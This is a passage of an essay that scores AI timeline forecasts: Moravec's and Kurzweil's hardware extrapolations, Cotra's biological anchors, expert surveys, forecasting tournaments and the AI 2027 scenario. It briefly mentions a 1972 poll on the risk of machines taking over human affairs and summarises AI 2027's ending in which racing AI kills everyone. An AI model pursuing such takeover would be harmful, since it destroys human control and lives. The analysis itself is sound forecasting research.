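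Moravec's earlier forecasts failed, or at least their conditions were never met. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could link a million chips and reach the necessary power in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s his estimate was 20 years, given the kind of effort that went into weapons laboratories. Nobody funded either effort, and AI researchers' computers stayed at about a million operations per second until around 1990 because, as prices fell, researchers bought cheaper machines rather than faster ones. Forecasting when a machine will be built therefore requires predicting what people will spend as well as how prices will change.

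Moravec was unusually open about his bridging assumption. "The arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing power," he wrote in his 1998 book. By then he had some evidence for this. When robotics researchers got computers 100 times faster in the 1990s, their robots began to do things that had seemed impossible, such as driving long distances at speed. In 1988 he had relied more on his experience with vision programs that needed far more computing power than he had.

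### Kurzweil and the counterfactual test

The inventor Ray Kurzweil applied the same kind of reasoning to the whole of society. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He extended Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, along with similar trends in computing. He then relied on his own judgement to predict how people would use the results. He also proposed a "Law of Accelerating Returns", which was supposed to explain the pace of both biological evolution and technological change.

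Armstrong and colleagues tested both laws as they had tested Robin Hanson's economic revolutions, by asking whether each would still have held if history had gone differently. The Law of Accelerating Returns fails this test badly. A meteor or a nearby gamma-ray burst could have delayed the evolution of life by millions of years, and a deadlier second Black Death could have ruined Europe before the Renaissance. Anyone who thinks the pace would have stayed the same despite such events has to reject much of what scientists and historians believe. Armstrong and colleagues found no evolutionary biologist or cosmologist who endorsed the law.

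Moore's law does much better. It is hard to imagine technological civilization surviving the past fifty years without exponential growth in computing power. The trend has also continued through several changes of technology. Armstrong and colleagues found one possible hidden condition, a free market, since Soviet computers fell far behind Western ones. So it was sensible to extrapolate the price of computing, though this doesn't show that cheap computing leads to intelligence.

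### Scoring Kurzweil's 2009

Armstrong and colleagues also checked how Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 turned out. They split the predictions into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers, who each worked through the list in a random order. One volunteer assessed all 172 and the others did at least ten each, for a total of 531 assessments. The researchers told the volunteers to count a statement as true if it had come true by 2011, and emphasized that it should have been useful to someone planning ahead in 1999.

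The volunteers gave 146 ratings of true, 82 of weakly true, 73 of weakly false and 172 of false, and in another 58 assessments they could not classify the statement. Armstrong and colleagues report this as 42% correct. A second group of volunteers, recruited through a website, was harsher, rating 57% false or weakly false, but that test was neither blinded nor randomized.

Armstrong and colleagues consider 42% impressive because many of the statements were specific. One predicted that people would combine spare computing power over the internet into virtual supercomputers with the hardware capacity of a human brain. But nobody knows what score a well-informed engineer would have got in 1999. Most of the statements also relied on the same trends, so they were not independent. If each pair had a correlation of just 0.1, the 172 statements would provide only as much evidence as about ten independent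 ones.

Kurzweil's own count was much higher. A review he commissioned gave him 102 out of 108, or 94%, and another gave him 127 out of 147. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that his model deserves more trust than his judgement, because someone who rates himself so generously is probably not learning much from his mistakes. The score therefore supports extending trends in computing, but it's a reason to be wary of his account of where they will lead.

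### Cotra's estimate of training

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra wrote a report for Open Philanthropy on when to expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She estimated the total computation needed to train such an AI, that is, to adjust a model on data until it performs well, whereas Moravec had estimated the computing power needed to run a mind.

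By Moravec's lower estimate, the brain does 10¹³ operations per second, or about 6 × 10²¹ in its first twenty years. Training OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced language model in 2020, took about 10²³ operations, roughly sixteen times as many, yet GPT-3 was still far from human-level. Its training took more operations than twenty years of brain activity even by Moravec's higher estimate. Either machines learn much less efficiently than people or the brain does far more computing than Moravec thought.

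Cotra therefore considered several possible requirements, which she called biological anchors, and took a weighted average. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) describes the main ones in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. The largest was all the computation done by animal brains throughout evolution. Others started from the human brain and varied how far ahead the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years. Cotra then projected how fast spending would rise, computing would get cheaper and researchers would find more efficient algorithms. According to Alexander's earlier *Biological Anchors* (2022), she estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

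Most AI forecasters now expect transformative AI earlier than Cotra's forecast of 2052, and most of the difference comes from her assumption about algorithmic progress. She assumed that better algorithms would make each unit of computation about 1.3 times as useful every year. The research group Epoch AI later estimated the figure at about 3. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who updated her model in 2023, expected effective computation, which also accounts for spending and prices, to grow 3.6-fold a year. Epoch measured 10.7-fold growth.

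A rough calculation shows how much the assumed growth rate matters. Alexander puts the gap between GPT-3 and the requirement at a factor of about a trillion. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would close it in about 22 years, in 2042, while growth of 10.7-fold a year would close it in 12, in 2032. Correcting only the figure for algorithms gives 2033. The full models are more complicated, but when John Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's version in 2025, it gave 2030.

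Cotra had based her figure mainly on a study of image-recognition programs, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. She lowered this rate because researchers could improve directly on a narrow test, while nobody could yet do that for transformative AI. Her reasoning was sensible, but the adjustment turned out to be in the wrong direction. The study had measured progress on an easy task, where most of the improvements had already been made, and later research found much faster progress on hard ones.

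She had warned readers that she had done "very little research" on algorithms and had spent less time on them than on any other part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed this and argued that such an elaborate model could depend on one or two weak guesses. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, pointed out that the model was overconfident because it used single values for uncertain inputs, such as her estimate for algorithms. Using a range would have raised the probability of early dates. She gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as today's typical forecast.

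By August 2022, Cotra had already moved her median from 2050 to 2040, as Stein-Perlman (2022) noted in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), she gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She cited surprisingly fast progress and the possibility that training on short tasks would be enough. She had also lowered the bar for what counted as transformative, so part of the change came from redefining what she was forecasting.

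### Is hardware what is missing?

McCarthy's objection applies to all these forecasts. A comparison with the brain shows how much computing power one intelligent system uses, but it doesn't show that a lack of computing power is what stops people from building another.

Yudkowsky developed this objection in 2021. He argued that the arrival of human-level AI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a mind needs given that knowledge. Forecasters can reliably graph only the first, and ignorance of either of the others is enough to make the predicted date unreliable. He also thought that the brain's computing isn't even a minimum, because neurons are slow and the brain wastes a great deal of energy, so someone who really understood intelligence could build a mind that needs less.

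Holden Karnofsky, who worked with Cotra at Open Philanthropy, replied that people were expecting too much precision. He titled his post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (Karnofsky). If repeating all the computation of evolution would surely be enough, the date when that becomes affordable is a rough upper limit, even if the calculation is strange. This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't support the median of 2052, which is the figure most people quoted.

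Moravec answered that knowledge depends on hardware too. He expected growing computing power to be "a platform to evolve the algorithms", because researchers can't tell whether an idea works until they have a machine fast enough to try it. If he was right, how soon people learn to build minds depends partly on the computing power available, and the graph is more useful than Yudkowsky allowed.

Later events partly support both sides. Cotra's forecast went wrong on algorithms, which Yudkowsky had called hard to quantify. He also expected AI before the 2050s, because people would look for a better approach if the existing one was going to take that long. But Alexander notes that no new approach on the scale Yudkowsky seemed to expect has appeared, and that researchers have been able to measure algorithmic progress in the units Cotra used. By Epoch's figures, computation grew 3.6-fold a year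 and algorithmic efficiency grew 3-fold. On a logarithmic scale, better algorithms account for about 46% of the combined growth, so they have mattered almost as much as hardware.

### Steady work and insight

Armstrong and colleagues distinguish steady work, which they call "grind", from insight, and this distinction helps to explain the same dispute. People can often predict the results of steady work well. Project managers, for instance, are good at estimating how long a project will take if they aren't directly involved in it. Moore's law is an extreme case because it averages the work of a huge number of engineers. Forecasters who rely on Moore's law usually assume that AI needs only steady work once the hardware exists, but Armstrong and colleagues think few have made a good case for this.

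They asked how anyone could predict when somebody would prove the Riemann hypothesis, and warned that forecasts of when AI would arrive would be far less reliable if building it was similarly difficult.

The proof surprised forecasters. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis but had found a new result on a related problem. The hypothesis itself was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago", according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Williams, and superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the hypothesis, by the end of the year. Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November.

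So Armstrong and colleagues were right that such a date is hard to predict. But the proof also weakens their contrast, because Claude is a product of the steady growth in computing. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search towards a setting where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. In *Man claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, Golden (2026) quotes him telling readers that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". If enough computing can produce insights, steady work may still solve a problem that needs one.

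It is too early to say how new the insight was. Tao had expected a proof to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between existing fields. After an initial look, Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof seemed to use the full power of modern work in several advanced areas, but would take time to digest. Mathematicians are also checking a rival 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo. If it holds up, Masullo reached the same goal without AI at almost the same time.

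### What has come true and what is still open

The growth of training computation since about 2012 strongly supports part of the mechanism behind these forecasts. Scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computation used to train it, have mostly held. Developers find these laws by training models of similar design at different sizes, so they are better evidence that computation improves performance than the fact that computers and AI improved over the same period. Unlike most of his colleagues in the 1970s, Moravec correctly believed that AI researchers were short of computing power.

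The growth in computation gives much less support to using the brain as a threshold. Hardware that met Moravec's 1988 figure existed by 2004, and no human-level AI followed. Alexander thinks that Cotra's assumptions about how far ahead an AI must plan may each have been wrong by a factor of ten or more, but that the errors were in opposite directions and largely cancelled out. He can't tell whether this was good design or luck. The AI Futures Project has since kept the computing trend but replaced the brain with measurements of AI. Its original model used the length of the coding tasks that AI could complete to estimate how much effective computation an automated programmer would need (*Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, 2026).

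The trend in training computation also does worse than Moore's law on the counterfactual test. Alexander notes that training runs abruptly began to grow much faster around 2010. That growth depended on a few companies choosing to spend far more, and Moravec had already seen how long a field can go without such spending. Cotra deserves credit for forecasting the increase fairly accurately, since it was much less certain than the fall in chip prices.

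On the six-part scale, Moravec's 1988 forecast earns 8 points out of 12 and Cotra's report earns 9. Both stated their bridging assumption with reasons and revised their forecasts openly. Moravec loses a point for evidence because he extrapolated from the retina to the whole brain, and both lose one for confidence. Kurzweil's book is too varied for a single grade. Several of the three forecasters' dates are still to come:

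| Forecast | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988: hardware to match the brain for $10 million | Before 2010 | Met by 2004, on his estimate of the brain |
| Moravec, 1988: machines equal people | 2028 | Open |
| Moravec, *Rise of the Robots*: robots start to rival people | 2050 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 1999: life in 2009 | 2009 | 42% true or weakly true |
| Kurzweil, 1999: later predictions | 2029 and 2099 | Open |
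| Cotra, 2020: even odds of transformative AI | 2052 | Open |
| Cotra, 2022: even odds, with a lower bar | 2040 | Open |

If human-level AI arrives in 2030, Moravec's 1988 date will have been two years too early and Cotra's 2020 median 22 years too late. Judged by outcome, Moravec's forecast would be much better, but it relied on a hardware threshold that computers passed decades before 2030. Cotra's main mistake was a single number that she had marked as her least researched. Crox could find that number, replace it and get a date of 2030. Finding and correcting a mistake in this way is much harder when the forecast happens to be right.

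## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments, 1972 to 2026

John Crox could correct Cotra's forecast because she had published the steps behind it. Survey answers rarely allow this, since a researcher who ticks "50 years" gives no steps to examine. A grader therefore has to leave three of the six parts of the grade blank (evidence, bridging assumption and answer to critics). Scoring them zero would be unfair to researchers who were never asked for their reasons.

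Readers can still check a numerical forecast given without its reasoning. People who have thought a question through should give much the same answer when its wording changes, predict better than a simple rule such as extending the trend, and change their answer by a sensible amount when there is news.

### The 1972 poll

The earliest known survey on human-level AI dates from 1972. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported the opinions of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to the field. According to Muehlhauser, 27% of them expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later still. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

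So nearly three quarters expected to wait more than 20 years, and the middle respondent probably expected about 40. Two years earlier, Darrach had told readers of *Life* that "give us 15 years" was a common remark among AI researchers. The poll suggests that, at least by 1972, Simon and Minsky's published forecasts were much more optimistic than the typical view in their field. It doesn't show what the same people would have said in 1960, before Dreyfus's report and the disappointments in machine translation. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues also consulted experts for *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (1973), which described machines as "still remote" from human-level thought.

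The 1972 poll also included a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs. About half of those who answered it called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie's article barely describes the poll's method and that he may not have run the poll himself. It also gives a slightly different reading of the results, in which almost everyone expected a wait of more than 20 years.

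Judged by outcome, the 27% were wrong by 1992 and the 32% by 2022, while the 42% can still be right. But nobody recorded why the 42% expected a long wait. Some may have reasoned as carefully as Shannon and others as badly as Taube. Nobody seems to have asked how confident they were either, so someone who was certain could have ticked the same box as someone who was guessing. Michie acknowledged that "an objective basis is lacking at present" for such forecasts, and that all anyone could do was collect subjective opinions.

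### Tasks and occupations

Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey on the question until 2005. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported a median estimate of a 50% chance of machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. To qualify, a machine only had to be able to do most human professions as well as a typical person.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues asked about a more demanding milestone in three larger surveys of people who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked most respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked the rest the same question about every *occupation*. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart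 and colleagues, 2024) reports the third and compares it with the second.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Even odds, all tasks | Even odds, all occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | About 740 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also beat them at every occupation. Yet in all three surveys, the forecast date for occupations was more than sixty years later than the date for tasks.

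Smaller changes of wording also changed the forecasts. In autumn 2023, some respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance that machines could do every task, and their answers put that point 17 years away. Others gave the probability for each of several fixed years, and their answers put it 34 years away. Answers to the question about occupations, from the same field that autumn, put human-level AI 93 years away.

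Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap between tasks and occupations. People may picture occupations as including physical work and tasks as mostly mental. Some may have estimated when employers would actually replace all workers, although they were told to consider only feasibility. The people who got the occupations question had also just estimated dates for four particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and named a job likely to be among the last automated. If thinking about particular jobs first can add decades to a forecast, the people who weren't asked to do so probably hadn't reasoned very far.

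Other details suggest the same. The 2016 survey took about 12 minutes and covered dozens of subjects. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they had thought about when human-level AI would arrive, a third said "a little" or "very little". Most respondents were experts in building a particular kind of program, and had no more reason to have worked out a date for human-level AI than a heart surgeon has to know when someone will cure cancer.

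The wording effect therefore suggests that many respondents made up their answers on the spot. Quick guesses by knowledgeable people are still useful, and the average of many can be more accurate than most of the individual guesses. But the exact year is unreliable. People can truthfully cite the largest survey of AI researchers then available for either 2047 or 2116, depending on how urgent they want to sound.

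Changes from one survey to the next are better evidence, because the wording stayed the same. The date for all tasks moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. The date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between those two surveys, so a large revision was reasonable. But the researchers' average had hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, even though GPT-3 and many other advances appeared in that period. They seem to have revised late and all at once, which would earn one point out of two for revision.

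Surveys of researchers have continued. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 on a survey in which more than half of the respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That is an opinion about what people should do, and a researcher could hold it whether they expected human-level AI early or late.

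### How the dated milestones fared

The surveys also asked about 32 narrower achievements, such as folding laundry or writing a good school essay. *Through a Glass Darkly* found that the dates from the 2016 survey were too early as often as too late. Levermore (2023) scored the same forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25.

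Levermore judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened by February 2023, and the experts scored 0.21. Their score would have worsened to about 0.27 if all their dates had been one and a half times as far away, and to 0.29 if all the dates had been closer by the same factor, so they had judged the overall pace well. When Levermore shuffled the dates among the milestones at random, the score worsened to 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that the experts also knew which areas would advance fastest.

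That second conclusion is doubtful. Levermore estimates that the experts expected about nine of the 32 milestones to have happened. Someone who also expected nine but had no idea which ones would have given each a 28% chance and scored 0.216, almost exactly the experts' score. Levermore's method rounded many of the experts' probabilities down, so the experts may deserve a slightly better score, but there is little sign that they could tell the early milestones from the late ones.

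The 2022 survey repeated the questions, and this time the forecasts were very inaccurate. According to Asterisk, nine milestones arrived earlier than the respondents had predicted and none arrived later. The respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. Some of the nine had already happened when the survey took place. For example, a program had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the respondents expected this in 2027. ChatGPT met five more milestones three months after the survey closed, and the respondents had expected those to take four to ten years. The expected order of the milestones had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with their actual order.

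Missing ChatGPT by a few years is forgivable, since few people outside OpenAI could have known how good it would be. It is harder to excuse missing the poker result. A computer vision specialist may never have heard of it, but it was certainly known in the field as a whole, and the question was about what the field could do.

One reader in the comments on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey* concluded that the 2016 group had just been lucky. In the *Asterisk* article, Scott Alexander suggests this could happen because people seem to have a fixed idea of how far away an easy, medium or hard problem should sound. Respondents in both surveys put easy problems about three years away, medium ones five to ten years away and very hard ones about fifty. Someone who always says "seven years" will be right if asked seven years before the event and wrong if asked a month before. The surveys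 were six years apart, and the median milestone date moved three years later between them, about halfway between keeping the same date and always giving the same number of years.

Researchers have also underestimated AI in mathematics. In a 2023 survey, they gave even odds that AI would be able to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis three years later. It is hard to predict when such insights will come, so a wrong median is understandable. But most of these respondents had just seen forecasts about language models turn out to be years too late.

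### Steinhardt's forecasters

Some forecasters spend more than 12 minutes on a question and are paid for accuracy. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on several tests of AI. These included MATH, a set of problems from secondary-school mathematics competitions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.

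The best model at the time solved about 7% of the MATH problems. The forecasters expected about 13% by the middle of 2022 and 52% by 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high. By the end of June 2022, Google's Minerva model had scored 50%. The forecast for MMLU was closer: forecasters expected 57%, and the result was 67.5%.

The MATH benchmark was only a few months old when the forecasters began, so they had little trend to extend. A central guess of 13% was reasonable on that evidence, provided they also left a real chance of a much higher score. They were also closer to the actual score than Steinhardt, who knew the subject far better than most of them. Still, models reached roughly the score they had predicted for 2025 in 2022, three years early, and anyone who forecast MATH scores after June 2022 could have known that.

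### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, began its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) that same month. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate, and tried to persuade one another. Participants could earn money for accuracy and for writing rationales that improved other people's forecasts. According to FRI's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, they stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

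Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what actually happened on four questions about AI. (QuALITY is a test of reading long passages.)

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts on AI |
|---|---|---|
| The score that models reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
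| The score that models reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score that models reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the mathematical olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended mostly on how fast language models would improve, so together they are closer to a single result, which on average favours the experts by about 3 to 1. That is some evidence for the experts, but too little to show that AI experts are generally better at forecasting AI.

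Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. They had been too optimistic about other technologies, such as cheap hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. They easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual participants did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the median did not clearly beat extending the trend.

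The simple rules had some advantage because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, and rules that predict nothing unusual do well on such questions. The result still matters for process evaluation, because a forecaster who departs from the trend is claiming to know something the trend doesn't show. On these questions, participants' reasons for departing from the trend did not make them more accurate on average.

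The tournament also asked about disasters up to 2100. The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause, compared with 1% for the median superforecaster, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Few people changed their minds, despite months of argument and a cash incentive to persuade. The expert sample was unusual in that about 42% had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that takes such risks very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Roughly half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

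Forecasters' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. This may be partly because the people most and least worried about AI had largely agreed on 45 shorter-range questions. If two groups make the same forecasts for 2024, the results for 2024 can't show which group is right about 2100.

The wording of the question also affects these estimates. In a related survey, the researchers gave some college graduates examples of very unlikely events, with their odds, before asking about the risk from AI. These graduates' estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. An FRI employee thought the effect would be weaker among tournament participants, because most of the experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A reader replied that even an effect a thousand times weaker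 would matter a great deal.

### Were the misses reasonable in 2022?

Participants had to explain their forecasts, which should make them easier to judge than bare numbers, but the explanations seem to have varied a lot in quality. In the discussion below the announcement, one participant remembered spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast, then waiting more than a week for any feedback, by which time the details had faded. The same participant found most other people's notes hastily written and hard to read. This is only one person's account, but it helps explain why months of debate changed so few minds.

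The evidence available at the time is a better basis for judging the forecasts than the quality of the notes. For MATH, participants knew Minerva's score from the first weeks of the tournament. Models had gone from 7% to 50% in little more than a year, and Steinhardt's forecasters had just wrongly expected slow progress on the same test. Progress could have stalled because the remaining problems were harder, but assigning only a 9.3% probability to the score that models later reached was too confident. The experts' 21.4% was easier to defend.

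The olympiad's problems are far harder than most of those in MATH, and competitors have to write full proofs, which are difficult for a program to learn to write and difficult to check automatically. The deadline was also less than three years away. A forecaster who looked only at what programs could do in 2022 had good reason to think gold unlikely by 2025.

But AI researchers surveyed that summer had given even odds that AI would match the top competitors in the Putnam, a very hard contest for university students, by 2027. In the survey six years earlier, the date had been 2051. The researchers' predictions for other milestones showed that they were poor forecasters, so nobody should have adopted their date without question. Still, anyone who gave their view even modest weight could hardly have put the chance of olympiad gold by 2025 as low as 2.3%. About 10% would have been reasonable,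 which is close to the experts' 8.6%.

The direction of the misses was forgivable and the experts' confidence was roughly right, but the superforecasters were too sure that little would happen. They usually start from how often things change, which works well in politics, where most years resemble the last, but badly for a quantity that has just multiplied by seven. Extending the trend is also an outside view, and it would have produced better forecasts on these questions.

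The tournament also asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, and if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1.

### The Institute's later panel

In 2025 the Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys experts and superforecasters about AI over several years. The median expert on the panel expects that by 2040 AI will be comparable to a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Many AI risk forecasters expect a much larger impact.

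The Institute asked LEAP panelists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events most resembled a "rapid" scenario, in which AI outdoes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. The average answer was 23%, which *Introducing LEAP*, the launch post, misreported as the chance that the average expert gave the scenario of happening by 2030. An expert who felt certain that 23% of panelists would choose "rapid" would answer 23%, even if they thought the scenario had no chance at all. After a reader objected, the Institute corrected its report.

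According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the panel's experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at about 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. In their rationales, people with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 statement that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems. People with low forecasts mostly didn't mention it or dismissed it as company talk.

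Neither group handled that evidence very well. A company has obvious reasons to exaggerate its progress, so the statement could not by itself justify a forecast near 81%. But it was specific, and it came from people who could see unpublished work, so a careful sceptic should have explained why it deserved little weight. If the proof that Alpöge found with Claude counts as AI solving the problem, the question resolved yes 14 years before its deadline. That outcome favours someone who said 81% over someone who said 30% by 2.7 to 1, but it doesn't make the reasoning behind the 81% any better.

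Panelists disagree just as much about programming. On the hardest part of one coding test, the median forecasts for 2030 are low, but a quarter of the superforecasters expect AI to solve at least 60% of the problems. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute says it will examine what else the most accurate panelists on such questions believe. That would be a better use of a track record than ranking people by a single overall score, because it might reveal which assumptions led to good forecasts.

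### The AI Digest survey of 2025

AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, asked people around the start of 2025 to predict where several measures would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses. Most respondents had found the survey through social media or a newsletter. Mueller would call them alarmists, since half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

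| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended AI research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple office tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
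| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

While the survey was open, OpenAI's o3 model raised the starting scores for SWE-bench and FrontierMath to about 72% and 24%, and many respondents knew this. The forecasts were still good. Respondents expected very fast progress on the tests, and most results were close to what they expected. They were less accurate about effects in the wider world, underestimating revenue by nearly half and overestimating how much the public would worry.

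Unusually, some respondents explained their forecasts, so we can see why particular numbers were wrong. On Cybench, several thought the tasks looked hard and forecast from that impression instead of extending the trend in scores. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because these might suggest that a model was dangerous and attract regulators. That was a sensible idea about companies' motives, but it needed evidence that they had held back results before.

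The revenue forecast was more reasonable than its error suggests. Many people assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, in line with recent experience. The survey also supplied an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch puts the true figure at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion, and tripling that gives $19.2 billion. The outdated figure therefore explains some of the miss, but the rest came from revenue growing about 4.8-fold, which very few people in or outside the industry had expected.

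Some respondents made a worse mistake by predicting RE-Bench scores above 1.82, though the details supplied with the survey implied that no system could score higher. Epoch suspects they hadn't considered the limit. A grader could mark these forecasts down without waiting for the result.

Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For revenue, only 58% of the ranges did. This is weak evidence of overconfidence, because all the respondents were forecasting the same number and one surprising year was enough to make many of their ranges miss it. Averaged over the seven measures in the table, about 77% of the ranges contained the answer, but seven related measures are too few to prove that the group is well calibrated.

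As in the tournament, short-range accuracy did little to settle the bigger disagreement. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same on the AI tests as people who expected it later, and the small difference in favour of the later group could easily be chance. The description of what they were predicting has also changed. Epoch describes a machine that is better at every task, apparently including physical ones, while the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes one that is better at every *cognitive* task. Someone who thinks robots will improve slowly could expect the two machines to arrive decades apart, and the same distinction may partly explain the gap between tasks and occupations in Grace's surveys.

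The most recent scores are consistent with the tournament's results. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results up to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI researchers had underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and developments they predicted would take six months usually took six to 18. Todd had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, which gave him a reason to find that progress was fast, but he also reports that his own forecasts for 2026 were too low.

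The insiders came closest, the opposite of what Ball would predict. But everyone Todd scored was forecasting the same burst of progress, so his scores together are little more than a single result.

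## The AI 2027 scenario, judged before and after

Outsiders criticized the reasoning behind the AI 2027 scenario in detail, including its computer code, within three months of publication. Hardly any of the scenario's predictions could be checked by then, so the criticism, whether or not it was right, did not rely on hindsight.

### What the scenario predicted, and how confidently

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, describes month by month how AI might overtake people by the end of 2027. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In 2025 the public gets clumsy AI assistants, while coding programs start to change programmers' work. In 2026 AI automates much of coding, and China combines its AI projects. In March 2027 OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder" and AI research speeds up sharply. By the end of that year the company has superintelligence,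 meaning AI far better than people at virtually all mental work. The scenario has two endings, one in which the race continues and AI kills everyone, and another in which the companies slow down and people survive.

The group did not quite expect all this in 2027, but a casual reader would have thought so, because the front page called the scenario a "best guess" and gave predictive accuracy as the goal. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a launch post by one of the scenario's writers, said that Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028 and that others on the team had later dates. It suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a 20% chance of events moving at least that fast. The year 2027 was the mode, or single most likely year, but the most likely year can still be unlikely. The group added a note about this to the front page only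 in November 2025.

### How the timeline model worked

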